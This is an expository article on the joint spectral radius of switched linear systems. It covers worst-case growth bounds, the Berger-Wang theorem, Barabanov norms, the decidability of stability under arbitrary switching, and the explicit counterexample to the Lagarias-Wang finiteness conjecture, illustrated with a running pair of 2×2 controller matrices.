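# The joint spectral radius and the computational hardness of deciding whether a switched system is stable

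## Switched systems and what it means for a problem to be hard

A switched system follows one of several rules at each step, and something outside the rules, such as an operator, a fault detector or a scheduler, determines which one. One example is a robot whose ordinary controller hands over to a backup. When the rules are linear, the joint spectral radius is the fastest rate at which the state can grow over all possible sequences of rules. If it is below 1, the system settles down whatever the sequence. The joint spectral radius is easy to define but computationally hard to approximate well, and no algorithm can answer a question that looks almost identical to "is this system stable?" Understanding these results requires a little linear algebra and some vocabulary from the theory of computation.

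### One linear rule

The state of a system at time t is a list of n numbers, x(t). For a vehicle, these might be the errors in position and speed, so the goal is the zero state. Under a linear rule, x(t+1) = A x(t), where A is an n×n matrix, so x(t) = A^t x(0). The system is stable if x(t) tends to zero from every starting state.

An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = λv. A trajectory that starts at v stays on the line through v, and each step multiplies it by λ. If λ is complex, the motion also turns. The absolute value |λ| gives the factor of growth or decay, and the largest |λ| is the spectral radius, ρ(A). If ρ(A) is 1 or more, a trajectory that starts at the matching eigenvector (or its real or imaginary part) does not converge to zero, so stability requires ρ(A) < 1.

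Proving that this condition is also sufficient requires a second way of measuring a matrix. The norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A lengthens any vector, for some fixed notion of length. It follows that ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖, a property called submultiplicativity. A norm below 1 guarantees shrinkage at every step, but many stable systems grow for a while first, so stability depends on the norms of high powers of A. Gelfand's formula, the starting point of *An explicit counterexample to the Lagarias-Wang finiteness conjecture* (Hare, Morris and colleagues, 2010), connects the two measures: ρ(A) is the limit of ‖A^t‖^(1/t) as t grows. If ρ(A) < 1 and r is any number between ρ(A) and 1, then ‖A^t‖ is at most r^t for all sufficiently large t. The length of x(t) is then at most r^t times that of x(0), so it goes to zero. The choice of norm does not affect the limit, because two norms differ by at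 most a constant factor and the t-th root of a constant tends to 1.

The matrix A = 0.9·[1 1; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, has both eigenvalues equal to 0.9. Its powers are A^t = 0.9^t·[1 t; 0 1], so if the system starts at (0, 1), its first coordinate at time t is t·0.9^t. This coordinate climbs to about 3.49 at steps 9 and 10, then falls to 0.26 by step 50 and 0.003 by step 100. The factor t causes the early growth but does not affect the long-run rate of decay.

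### Two controllers on one plant

In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled. Suppose its state x(t) obeys x(t+1) = F x(t) + G u(t), where u(t) is the input, and a controller sets u(t) = K x(t). Together, the plant and controller form a closed loop, which follows the linear rule x(t+1) = (F + GK) x(t). A second controller with a different gain matrix K gives a second closed-loop matrix. If the system switches between the two controllers, each rule is called a mode, and the switching signal is the sequence of modes used at each step. The state after t steps is x(0) multiplied by a product of t closed-loop matrices, in the order given by the switching signal.

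The running example is the pair a·M1 and a·M2, with

M1 = [1 1; 0 1], M2 = [1 0; 1 1],

and a scale a between 0 and 1. Read a·M1 as the closed loop under a task controller and a·M2 as the closed loop under a backup controller. A plant that does this is easy to write down. Left alone, it multiplies both coordinates by a. The task controller adds a times the second coordinate to the first, and the backup controller adds a times the first to the second. (The plant needs two independent inputs, since the difference between M1 and M2 is invertible and a single input can change the closed loop only by a matrix of rank one.) Nobody would design these controllers for a real machine. The pair is useful because its products are simple enough to work out by hand, and because it has a history in the subject: Hare and colleagues studied a close relative, in which the scale multiplies the second matrix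 only.

Each mode alone has spectral radius a and is therefore stable for every a below 1, but this does not determine whether switching between them is stable. *The Joint Spectral Radius* (Jungers 2009), the standard monograph, opens with two matrices that show why. Each turns the plane by 1.5 radians, a little less than a quarter turn, then doubles one coordinate (the second for the first matrix, the first for the other) and multiplies everything by 2/3. Both have spectral radius 0.9428. When the first matrix acts repeatedly on a vector along the first axis, the first turn brings the vector close to the second axis, where it grows by a factor of about 4/3. The next turn brings it back towards the first axis, where it shrinks by a factor of about 2/3, so over two steps it loses about a ninth of its length. When the two matrices alternate, every turn carries the vector close to the axis that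 the current matrix stretches, so it grows by a factor of about 4/3 at each step and diverges. The spectral radius of the two-step product is 1.751, slightly less than 16/9 because 1.5 radians falls short of a quarter turn.

A switched system therefore needs its own definition of stability. Jungers remarks that the literature contains several that are not equivalent, and settles on the natural one, stability under arbitrary switching, which requires x(t) to tend to zero for every starting state and every sequence of modes. Assuming arbitrary switching is cautious, and it suits systems whose handovers no one can predict, for example because they depend on a human operator or on sensor faults. With two modes there are 2^t switching signals of length t, more than a trillion at 40 steps, so simulation can sample only a few of them. For the running pair, whether all signals lead to zero depends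 on a and on how fast the worst long products of M1 and M2 grow.

### Where the idea came from

Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang defined that worst-case growth rate in a three-page note in 1960. According to Kozyakin's *An annotated bibliography on the convergence of matrix products* (2023), the idea came from work on matrices. Rota and Strang then noticed that the same reasoning held in any normed algebra, whose elements can be added and multiplied and have a size. They presented the note as an elementary discussion of a notion that seemed useful in certain contexts. Few people took it up for three decades. Of the more than 460 entries in Kozyakin's list, which covers the convergence of matrix products in general, 47 date from before 1993.

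Research on wavelets changed that. A wavelet is a short wave-like function whose shifted and rescaled copies together represent a signal. Wavelets are often constructed from a dilation equation, which expresses a function as a weighted sum of copies of itself at half the width. The weights are arranged in two matrices. To find the function near a point, one multiplies these matrices in the order of the point's binary digits. Every sequence of digits belongs to some point, so every order of multiplication occurs, and whether the function is continuous depends on the worst-case growth of the products. Ingrid Daubechies and Jeffrey Lagarias used this approach in the early 1990s, and Christopher Heil and Strang connected the continuity of wavelets to the joint spectral radius of the two matrices in 1995.

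Control theorists and numerical analysts had reached similar questions from different problems. In 1969 Chazan and Miranker analysed "chaotic relaxation", a way of solving linear equations on parallel processors that exchange results irregularly, so that no one controls the order of the updates. In 1995 Leonid Gurvits published a study of switched linear systems under arbitrary switching, then called discrete linear inclusions, and gave criteria for all products of their matrices to tend to zero. Jungers credits the wavelet application with the surge of research in the mid-1990s, and lists later uses from number theory to network security.

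### Decision problems and the cost of solving them

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about each input in some infinite class, and each input is an instance of the problem. For example, determining whether a given matrix is stable is a decision problem, but finding its spectral radius is not, because the answer is a number (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 1999, *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*).

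The size of an instance is the number of bits needed to write it down. An integer takes roughly as many bits as it has binary digits, and a fraction takes the bits of its numerator plus those of its denominator. The running pair with a = 9/10 has six nonzero entries of eight bits each, so it takes about fifty bits. With a = 0.7493265, the same two matrices take roughly five times as many. Entries have to be integers or fractions, since a computer cannot read an infinite string of digits. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) point out in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* that this restriction hardly weakens a negative result, because a question that is hard for rational inputs stays hard when all real inputs are allowed.

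An algorithm solves a decision problem if it halts with the right answer on every instance. It runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time on instances of size s grows no faster than some fixed power of s. The stability of a single matrix can be decided in polynomial time. An n × n matrix A is stable exactly when the equation A P Aᵀ + I = P has a positive-definite solution P, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A and I is the identity matrix. The equation is linear in the entries of P, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time and then check whether P is positive definite by computing n determinants. By contrast, two matrices have 2^T products of length T, so the work of forming them all doubles with each extra step.

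A reduction from problem B to problem A is an algorithm that turns any instance of B into an instance of A with the same answer. For example, deciding whether all roots of a polynomial have absolute value below 1 reduces to deciding whether a matrix is stable, because it is easy to write down a matrix whose eigenvalues are those roots. A fast reduction from B to A, followed by a fast algorithm for A, is a fast algorithm for B. Matrix stability can be decided quickly, so the polynomial question can be too. Hardness proofs use the contrapositive, that if B is hard and has a fast reduction to A, then A is hard too.

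The usual source of hard problems is the class NP, the decision problems for which every yes-instance has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is zero-one integer programming, which asks whether some assignment of zeros and ones satisfies a given system of linear equations and inequalities. Anyone given such an assignment can check it by substitution, but finding one appears to be much harder. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that NP contains hardest problems, to which every other problem in the class reduces in polynomial time, and zero-one integer programming is among these. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as all of NP in this sense. An example from control is deciding whether every matrix with entries in given intervals is stable in the continuous-time sense. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would show that NP equals P, the class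 of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. Computer scientists widely believe that the two classes differ, and every claim that an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm depends on that belief.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, however slow, halts with the right answer on every instance. Undecidability results do not depend on a conjecture. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. If we run the program and it stops, the answer is yes, but if it is still running after a year, we cannot tell whether it will stop later. The halting problem is therefore semi-decidable, which means that some algorithm halts and answers yes on every yes-instance but may run forever on the others. If a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, since we can run the two procedures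 side by side until one finishes. An undecidable problem can therefore have such a procedure for at most one of its two answers.

### A theorem about a class of inputs

All these terms describe problems, which are infinite classes of instances, rather than single instances. A fixed pair of matrices is either stable or not, so one of two very short programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", gives the correct answer. Finding out which one may take real work, but no theorem on NP-hardness or undecidability can rule out doing so for that pair. Such a theorem rules out a single method that succeeds, or succeeds quickly, on every instance in the class.

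Whether a problem is decidable can depend on which inputs are allowed. In Post's correspondence problem, the input is a list of pairs of words, and the question is whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, gives the same text when the first words are joined as when the second words are joined. Blondel and Tsitsiklis report in their survey that this is decidable for lists of two pairs and undecidable for lists of seven. They also give examples of problems that are hard in the worst case but often manageable in practice. The knapsack problem, which is to choose items of the greatest total value within a weight limit, is NP-hard, but a simple method solves it in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of items times the largest value, which is practical unless the values are enormous. Branch-and-bound methods need exponential time on some inputs but run fairly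 fast on many that people care about.

If a class of problems is hard, any larger class that contains it is also hard, but a smaller class within it may be easy. The running pair, for example, is a very small class with one free number a, and its stability can be worked out by hand. Similarly, even if a theorem shows that the problem is hard for the class of all finite sets of rational matrices, a quick test may still exist for the closed loops that one engineering team builds. Showing that the team's own problem is hard requires a proof that the hard instances, or encodings of them, occur among the systems the team can produce.

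## The joint spectral radius and why it measures worst-case growth exactly

Let Σ be the set of matrices of a switched system, one for each mode, and let N(t) be the largest norm of any product of t matrices from Σ. Under arbitrary switching, N(t) is the largest factor by which the state can grow in t steps, and N(t)^(1/t) is the corresponding average factor per step. The joint spectral radius ρ is the limit of N(t)^(1/t) as t tends to infinity. If Σ contains a single matrix, ρ is the ordinary spectral radius, by Gelfand's formula.

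### Why the limit exists

A product of length s + t splits into a product of length s and one of length t, so submultiplicativity gives N(s+t) ≤ N(s)N(t). By Fekete's lemma, a classical result about sequences with this property, the averages N(t)^(1/t) converge to their infimum, the greatest number that does not exceed any of them.

To prove this, we fix a length s and write any longer length as t = qs + r, with r smaller than s. Cutting a product of length t into q blocks of length s and a remainder shows that N(t) ≤ C·N(s)^q, where C bounds the norms of all products shorter than s. Taking t-th roots gives N(t)^(1/t) ≤ C^(1/t)·N(s)^(q/t). As t grows, C^(1/t) tends to 1 and q/t tends to 1/s, so this bound tends to N(s)^(1/s). The limit superior of N(t)^(1/t) is therefore at most N(s)^(1/s) for every s, so the sequence converges to its infimum ρ, and every N(s)^(1/s) is an upper bound on ρ.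 The choice of norm does not matter, for the same reason as with a single matrix.

The largest row sum is a convenient norm for the running pair with a = 1. The values of N(t) are then the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, because the largest possible coordinate at each step is the sum of the two largest before it. The averages per step are 2, 1.732, 1.710 and 1.682, and N(10) = 144 gives 1.644. These averages are falling towards a limit, but a list of upper bounds is not enough to determine it.

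### Lower bounds from eigenvalues

Take any product P of length t and repeat its modes in the same order forever. After k rounds the state is P^k x(0), and by Gelfand's formula ‖P^k‖ grows at the rate ρ(P) per round, or ρ(P)^(1/t) per step. The worst switching signal is at least as bad as this periodic one. If R(t) is the largest spectral radius among the products of length t, it follows that for every t

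R(t)^(1/t) ≤ ρ ≤ N(t)^(1/t).

Most methods for computing ρ narrow the gap between the lower and upper bounds. Sometimes very short products are enough to make this gap small. For the two rotating matrices from the opening of Jungers's monograph, the two-step product shows that ρ is at least √1.751 = 1.323. Neither matrix stretches any vector by more than 4/3, so ρ is at most 1.333.

For the running pair the two sides meet. The square of a matrix's Euclidean norm, the one based on ordinary length, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix's transpose times the matrix. For M1 this product is [1 1; 1 2], whose largest eigenvalue is (3 + √5)/2 = 2.618, so M1 has norm √2.618 = 1.618. M2 is the transpose of M1 and has the same norm. Each mode of the running pair therefore has norm 1.618a, and ρ ≤ 1.618a. In the other direction, the two-step product is a²·M1M2 = a²·[2 1; 1 1], which has spectral radius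 2.618a². Taking the square root gives ρ ≥ 1.618a. Hence ρ = 1.618a exactly, where 1.618 stands for the golden ratio (1 + √5)/2. (Jungers treats the same pair with a = 1 but prints the square root of the golden ratio, which is a slip: the golden ratio is already the square root of 2.618.)

The system is stable when a is below 1/1.618 = 0.618. At a = 0.6, ρ is 0.971. The Euclidean norm of each mode is also 0.971, so after 100 steps the state has shrunk to at most about 5% of its initial length under any switching signal. At a = 0.65, ρ is 1.052, and alternating the two controllers multiplies the state (1.618, 1) by about 155 in 100 steps. For every a from 0.618 up to 1, each controller works on its own, but the system that switches between them is not stable.

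The same argument gives ρ exactly in a physical example. Citro, Petrillo and Sornette (2026), in *Chaos without Local Spectral Instability in a Kicked Oscillator*, study a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring with friction, that is kicked at regular intervals with a strength that depends on its position. A small deviation from its course evolves by matrices of the form [0 1; −b c], where b = 0.9 reflects the damping and c varies with the position, between −μ and μ for μ = 1.7076. All these matrices have the same spectral radius, √0.9 = 0.949. In a suitably weighted length, none of them stretches a vector by more than a factor of (μ + √(μ² + 4b))/2 = 2.13. In the weighted coordinates, the matrix for one extreme value of c is minus the transpose of the matrix for the other, so alternating the two achieves this factor at every step, and ρ equals this bound exactly.

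Small deviations in the actual oscillator grow much more slowly than this, by a factor of about 1.11 per step on its chaotic trajectories, because the motion itself determines which values of c occur and in what order. Citro and colleagues took 200,000 of these matrices from one trajectory and multiplied them in other orders. A random order raised the growth factor to 1.20, and sorting the matrices by c lowered it to 0.949. The joint spectral radius is the maximum over all orders, so it can greatly overstate the growth of a system in which the state, chance or a controller picks the mode. It measures neither the average growth under random switching nor the slowest growth a controller can achieve.

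### A norm made for the system

The Euclidean norm happens to work well for the running pair. Rota and Strang observed in 1960 that every system has a norm that works almost as well, because ρ is the infimum, over all norms, of the largest norm of a single mode, with no products involved. One half of this follows from the upper bound above with t = 1, which shows that ρ is at most N(1) in any norm. The other half requires finding, for each number r above ρ, a norm in which every mode has norm at most r.

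Berger and Wang (1992), in *Bounded Semigroups of Matrices*, build such a norm from the products. Given any length |x|, they define a new length |x|* as the largest value of |Px|/r^t over all t and all products P of length t, including t = 0, where P is the identity. The maximum is finite because N(t)^(1/t) tends to ρ, which is below r, so N(t)/r^t tends to zero. For any mode A, |Ax|* is the largest value of |PAx|/r^t, which equals r times the largest value of |PAx|/r^(t+1). Since PA is a product of length t + 1, it is among the products that define |x|*, so |Ax|* ≤ r|x|*, as required.

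If ρ is below 1, we can choose r below 1 too, and then every mode shrinks the new length at every step. The new length is therefore a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that falls at every step and so proves convergence to zero. If it has a finite description, it is also a certificate, a finite object that can be checked to prove stability. The formula does not give such a description, since it involves infinitely many products, but it does show that a suitable norm exists for every stable system.

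An extremal norm is one in which no mode has norm greater than ρ, and not every set has one. For example, M1 alone has ρ = 1. If it had norm 1 in some norm, its powers would stay bounded, but the corner entry of M1^t is t. Jungers proves that an extremal norm exists exactly when some constant K satisfies N(t) ≤ K·ρ^t for all t. It is enough for the set to be irreducible, meaning that the modes share no invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The running pair is irreducible because the only line M1 maps to itself is the horizontal axis, and for M2 it is the vertical axis.

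An irreducible finite set has an even better norm, called a Barabanov norm after Nikita Barabanov. In this norm no mode stretches any vector by more than ρ, and for every vector at least one mode stretches it by exactly ρ. Breuillard (2021), in *On the joint spectral radius*, gives a short construction that divides all matrices by ρ and measures x by the largest size that products of the scaled matrices can give it, in the limit of ever longer products. The Euclidean norm is extremal for the running pair but is not a Barabanov norm, since neither mode stretches (1, 0) by more than 1.414a, which is less than ρ. Kozyakin (2025), in *Notes on Simplifying the Construction of Barabanov Norms*, points out that with such a norm one could in practice produce a fastest-growing trajectory from any starting state by choosing at each step a mode that stretches the state by exactly ρ. However, explicit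 Barabanov norms are available only in rare cases.

If the modes do share an invariant subspace, one change of coordinates puts them all in block upper triangular form. The joint spectral radius of the set is then the largest of the joint spectral radii of the diagonal blocks. The off-diagonal blocks can add a polynomial factor to the growth, but they cannot change its exponential rate. Many proofs therefore treat the irreducible case first and then apply it block by block.

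### The Berger-Wang theorem

The upper bounds N(t)^(1/t) converge to ρ by definition, but nothing so far guarantees that the lower bounds R(t)^(1/t) come close. The worst switching signals might never repeat, and every periodic signal might produce noticeably slower growth. Daubechies and Lagarias defined the growth rate by eigenvalues, as the upper limit of R(t)^(1/t), and conjectured that it equals ρ. An upper limit is necessary because the sequence itself may not converge. For the pair [0 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 0], for example, R(t) is 1 when t is even and 0 when t is odd. Berger and Wang proved the conjecture for every bounded set of matrices, which includes every finite set. The equality can fail for unbounded sets. The matrices [1 k; 0 1] with k = 1, 2, 3, ... have products of arbitrarily large norm at every length, but all of these products have spectral radius 1.

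For a switched system, the theorem means that if ρ is above 1, some finite product of the matrices has spectral radius above 1. Repeating the corresponding pattern of modes forever makes the state diverge from some initial state. Such a pattern can be checked by computing the eigenvalues of its product, which is a single matrix. The theorem guarantees patterns with growth rates arbitrarily close to ρ, but not necessarily one that reaches ρ.

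The original proof is algebraic. Berger and Wang scale the matrices so that ρ = 1, reduce to irreducible blocks, and suppose that the eigenvalue rate is below 1. Then every limit of products of increasing length has only zero eigenvalues. By a theorem of Levitzki about families of such matrices, all these limits must be zero, which contradicts ρ = 1.

A later proof by Ludwig Elsner, which Breuillard and Jungers both present, is easier to picture. With ρ scaled to 1, every vector has a mode that preserves its length in a Barabanov norm. A trajectory that starts at length 1 and uses such a mode at each step stays on the unit sphere forever. Because the sphere is compact, the trajectory must come back arbitrarily close to a point it has visited before. The product P of the modes used between two such visits moves the earlier point z only slightly and has norm at most 1. A lemma of linear algebra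 then shows that P has an eigenvalue within C·|Pz − z|^(1/n) of 1, where C depends only on the dimension n. Closer returns give eigenvalues closer to 1, so the eigenvalue rate is also 1.

The general guarantees on how long the products must be are weak. Breuillard shows that, for n×n matrices, products of length at most 2n³ times 8 + 5 log₂ n (rounded up) always include one whose rate per step is at least half of ρ. For 2×2 matrices this bound is 208, whereas the running pair reaches the exact value at length 2. Epperlein and Wirth (2023), in *The joint spectral radius is pointwise Hölder continuous*, derive from earlier work that the best rate among products of length up to t falls short of ρ by at most a fraction Λ/t, where Λ again depends only on the dimension. *The Berger-Wang formula for order-preserving homogeneous maps on cones* (2025) gives an analogue of the theorem for certain nonlinear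 maps of nonnegative vectors.

### Stability and the boundary case

*On the differentiability of the value function of switched linear systems* (Berger, 2025; this is Guillaume Berger, not the Marc Berger of the theorem) defines ρ using trajectories rather than matrix products, as the infimum of all numbers r for which some constant C satisfies |x(t)| ≤ C·r^t·|x(0)| for every starting state, every switching signal and every t. This agrees with the first definition because N(t)/r^t stays bounded when r is above ρ and grows without limit when r is below it. If ρ is below 1, all trajectories therefore converge to zero at least as fast as one common exponential rate.

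The converse is less obvious. Stability requires only that each trajectory tends to zero, and the trajectories might not share a common rate of decay. Jungers gives an example with an infinite set of matrices, consisting of half the identity matrix and [0 k; 0 0] for every real k. Any product that contains two matrices of the second kind is zero, and a signal that uses fewer than two of them halves the state at all but at most one step. So every trajectory tends to zero. But k can be arbitrarily large, so N(t) is infinite for every t.

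A system with finitely many modes cannot behave like this. Suppose ρ is at least 1 and the set is irreducible. In a Barabanov norm, some mode multiplies the current state's norm by exactly ρ, and choosing such a mode at every step gives a trajectory whose norm never falls below its initial value. If the set is reducible, the same construction works inside a diagonal block whose joint spectral radius is at least 1, if the coordinates that feed into the block start at zero. A switched system with finitely many modes is therefore stable under arbitrary switching exactly when ρ is below 1.

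At ρ = 1 the system is not stable, but its worst trajectories may stay bounded or grow slowly. An irreducible set is product-bounded, meaning that a single bound holds for the norms of all its finite products. For example, with the running pair at a = 1/1.618, no product has Euclidean norm above 1, and alternating the modes moves the state from (1.618, 1) to (1, 1.618) and back indefinitely. In a reducible set, the blocks can reinforce one another and produce growth, as in M1 alone, whose powers grow like t. For n×n matrices, growth at ρ = 1 is at most a constant times t^(n−1).

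When ρ = 1, growth always follows a whole power of t for a single matrix, but not necessarily for several. Varney and Morris (2022), in *On marginal growth rates of matrix products*, construct a pair for which N(t) stays within constant factors of the cube root of t, and they cite earlier work on sets whose growth follows no single power. Because ρ is 1 in all these cases, no estimate of ρ, however accurate, can show whether the products of a system on the boundary are bounded. A polynomial factor can also multiply the exponential when ρ is not 1. Epperlein and Wirth give the bound Θ·t^(n−1)·ρ^t for products of length t, where the constant Θ depends on the set. If ρ is below 1, the exponential decay eventually outweighs the polynomial growth.

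### Errors in the matrices, blended controllers and transient peaks

The joint spectral radius ρ varies continuously with the matrices, which makes it a useful measure of stability because engineers know the matrices of a real system only approximately. Suppose that every mode has norm at most r in some norm, with r below 1. If each matrix changes by less than 1 − r in that norm, every mode still has norm below 1, so the system stays stable. The same reasoning shows that ρ cannot suddenly rise. Breuillard notes that it cannot suddenly fall either, because by the Berger-Wang theorem some finite product has a rate close to ρ, and the eigenvalues of that product vary continuously with the matrices.

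Although ρ is continuous, a small error in the matrices can change it by a much larger amount. The matrix [0 1; ε 0] has spectral radius √ε, so changing one entry from zero to a millionth raises the spectral radius from zero to a thousandth. Wirth proved in 2002 that near an irreducible set the change is at most proportional to the error. For finite sets in general, Epperlein and Wirth show that an error of size δ changes ρ by at most a constant times δ^α, where α can be any number below 1/n and the constant depends on the set. It is still unknown whether a single constant, with the exponent 1/n, works for all nearby sets.

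Many systems blend two controllers instead of switching abruptly between them, for example by phasing one out while phasing the other in. If the input at some step is θ times the first controller's input plus 1 − θ times the second's, with θ between 0 and 1, the closed-loop matrix is the same weighted average of the two closed-loop matrices. Such averages make up the convex hull of Σ, and replacing Σ by its convex hull doesn't change ρ. This is because a product of t blends expands into a weighted average of length-t products of the original modes, so its norm is at most N(t). A proof of stability under arbitrary switching therefore also covers every blend, even if the shares change at each step.

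The stability of the separate controllers does not give this protection. At a = 0.7, each mode of the running pair has spectral radius 0.7, but a constant half-and-half blend has the closed-loop matrix 0.7·[1 0.5; 0.5 1], with spectral radius 1.05, so the blended system diverges without any switching. At a = 0.65, the same blend has spectral radius 0.975 and is stable, but alternating the controllers diverges. Testing one blend therefore cannot replace finding ρ. All blends and all switching signals are safe together only when a is below 0.618.

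The joint spectral radius does not measure how far the state may move before it settles. If the first coordinate of the running pair at a = 0.6 is a position in metres, recording it in centimetres turns the two modes into 0.6·[1 100; 0 1] and 0.6·[1 0; 0.01 1]. A change of units does not affect eigenvalues, so ρ is still 0.971. But the state (0, 1) now goes to (60, 0.6) in one step. With a factor of 10,000 instead of 100, the peak would be a hundred times higher and ρ would still be the same.

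*Duality results for the joint spectral radius and transient behavior*, by Plischke and Wirth, bounds such peaks by comparing a first norm, in which every mode has norm at most r, with a second that measures what the user cares about. The eccentricity of the first norm is the ratio of its largest to its smallest value over all vectors of length 1 in the second. Every product of length t then has norm at most the eccentricity times r^t in the second norm. In the example, length in the original units has eccentricity 100 relative to length in the new ones, so the bound is 100·0.971^t, which falls below 1 only after 156 steps. The paper also shows that, when the products are bounded, some norm has an eccentricity exactly equal to the highest peak, so the method gives the exact peak if one can find that norm. A vehicle that must stay within its lane needs a bound of this kind as well as ρ below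 1, because it can leave the lane during the peak and still converge to the centre afterwards.

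## Whether a finite search can settle stability

The bounds R(t)^(1/t) ≤ ρ ≤ N(t)^(1/t) suggest a procedure for deciding whether a switched system is stable. For t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the procedure forms every product of t matrices. It stops and returns "stable" if all of them have norm below 1, or "unstable" if one has spectral radius above 1. Otherwise it goes on to the next length. When the entries are rational, a computer can carry out both tests without rounding errors. With the largest absolute row sum as the norm, the norm of each product is a fraction. For the other test, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) point out in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* that Tarski's decision procedure can compare a spectral radius with 1 exactly.

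### When the search ends

The search ends whenever ρ differs from 1. If ρ is below 1, N(t) eventually falls below 1, which proves the system stable. If ρ is above 1, the Berger-Wang theorem guarantees that some finite product has spectral radius above 1, which proves the system unstable.

For the running pair at a = 0.65, the search returns "unstable" at length 2, where the product of the two modes has spectral radius 1.106. At a = 0.6, with the largest row sum as the norm, N(t) for t = 1 to 6 is 1.2, 1.08, 1.08, 1.04, 1.01 and 0.98, so the search returns "stable" at length 6. The search takes far longer close to the boundary. At a = 0.618, where ρ is 0.99995, N(t) in the same norm first falls below 1 at length 2,868, and the number of products of that length has 864 digits. With the Euclidean norm, the search would return "stable" for the same case at length 1.

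If ρ is exactly 1, N(t) is at least 1 and R(t) is at most 1 for every t, so the search runs forever. In some of these cases, it can stop if we change it to return "unstable" as soon as a spectral radius is at least 1. This is correct because repeating the modes of a product with spectral radius exactly 1 keeps some trajectory from converging to zero. For the pair [0 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 0], the changed search stops at length 2.

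Accepting a small margin of error avoids the boundary case. For any small ε > 0, one can run the search in parallel on the original matrices and on the same matrices multiplied by 1 + ε. If ρ is below 1, the first search ends. If ρ is 1 or more, the scaled matrices have a joint spectral radius above 1, so the second search ends. At least one search therefore always stops, proving either that the system is stable or that ρ is above 1/(1 + ε). So an algorithm can always approximate ρ, and only the exact comparison with 1 could be undecidable.

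### Three questions about the value 1

Three questions about a set of matrices sound alike but can have different answers. The strict question asks whether ρ is below 1, which is stability under arbitrary switching. The non-strict question asks whether ρ is at most 1. The boundedness question asks whether the set is product-bounded. A yes to the strict question implies boundedness, and boundedness implies a yes to the non-strict question, but neither implication can be reversed:

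| Modes | ρ | Is ρ below 1? | Are the products bounded? | Is ρ at most 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6·M1 and 0.6·M2 | 0.971 | yes | yes | yes |
| [0 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 0] | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| M1 alone | 1 | no | no | yes |
| M1 and M2 | 1.618 | no | no | no |

The two-sided search recognises every system with ρ below 1 and every system with ρ above 1, but not those with ρ = 1. An algorithm for the strict question would also have to classify these remaining systems as unstable, and one for the non-strict question would have to classify them as stable. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide the non-strict question or boundedness, even for two matrices. They said it was unclear whether their result had any bearing on the strict question.

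### The finiteness conjecture

A set of matrices has the finiteness property if some product P of length t satisfies ρ(P)^(1/t) = ρ. Repeating the modes of P then produces the fastest possible growth. In 1995 Jeffrey Lagarias and Yang Wang conjectured that every finite set of real matrices has this property. Gurvits independently asked an equivalent question, whether a system must be stable if every periodic switching signal drives the state to zero.

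*A Poincaré-Bendixson Theorem for Bebutov Shifts and Applications to Switched Systems* (Bochi and Morris, 2026) explains why the two are equivalent. Suppose that no finite product attains ρ, and divide all the matrices by ρ. Every finite product now has spectral radius below 1, so every periodic signal drives the state to zero. But the scaled set has joint spectral radius 1, so the system is not stable.

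Lagarias and Wang noted that their conjecture would make the strict question decidable. The argument uses the modified search, which answers "unstable" when a spectral radius is at least 1. We already know that this search ends whenever ρ differs from 1. If ρ = 1 and the set has the finiteness property, some product has spectral radius exactly 1, and the search finds it after finitely many steps. So the search always ends with the right answer. It does not need to know the length of that product in advance, and the argument gives no bound on the running time. (Blondel and Tsitsiklis showed that a stronger conjecture, in which an algorithm could compute a sufficient length from the matrices, is false.)

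### A pair whose worst signal never repeats

The conjecture is false. Thierry Bousch and Jean Mairesse showed in 2002 that a certain family of pairs of 2×2 matrices contains a counterexample, but they did not identify one. In 2003, Vincent Blondel, Jacques Theys and Alexander Vladimirov gave a more elementary proof, showing that the finiteness property fails for the pair M1 and αM2 for some α between 0 and 1. Hare and colleagues then found an explicit counterexample in this family, at α ≈ 0.7493265.

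The powers of M1 or M2 alone grow only like t, so exponential growth requires both matrices. But each use of αM2 also multiplies the product by α, so the fastest-growing signals use it less often as α falls. Hare and colleagues prove that each α has exactly one best share of steps for αM2, and that every signal with growth rate ρ has this share in the long run. The best share rises continuously from 0 at α = 0 to one half at α = 1, so it takes every value in between, including irrational ones. A repeating pattern of t steps that uses αM2 k times has the rational share k/t, so no repeating pattern can attain ρ when the best share is irrational.

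To find a specific α, Hare and colleagues chose the irrational share (3 − √5)/2 = 0.382. They also proved that the best signals spread the two modes as evenly as possible, so that any two stretches of equal length differ by at most one in how often they use αM2. If 1 stands for M1 and 2 for αM2, the patterns

1, 12, 121, 12112, 12112121, ...

approach such a signal. From the third pattern on, each consists of the previous one followed by the one before that. Their lengths are Fibonacci numbers, and the share of 2s tends to 0.382.

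For any two neighbouring patterns, there is a value of α at which they grow equally fast. The patterns of lengths 2 and 3 tie at 0.776, those of lengths 3 and 5 at 0.746, those of lengths 5 and 8 at 0.7494, and those of lengths 8 and 13 at 0.749327. These values converge to the counterexample. Hare and colleagues turn the limit into a formula by replacing each spectral radius with the trace of the product, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is a whole number when the scale α is left out:

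α = lim (τ_n^F(n+1) / τ_(n+1)^F(n))^((−1)^n).

Here F(n) is the n-th Fibonacci number, and the traces τ_n are 2, 2, 3, 4, 10, 37, 366 and so on. From the fourth on, each trace is the product of the previous two minus the trace three places back.

At this α, ρ is 1.409247. Repeating the two-step pattern gives a rate of 1.4006, the three-step pattern 1.4089 and the five-step pattern 1.409245, so short patterns come close to ρ without reaching it. Dividing both matrices by ρ gives a system in which every periodic signal drives every state to zero, but one non-repeating signal keeps some state away from zero forever. Neither the two-sided search nor its modified form ever ends on this system.

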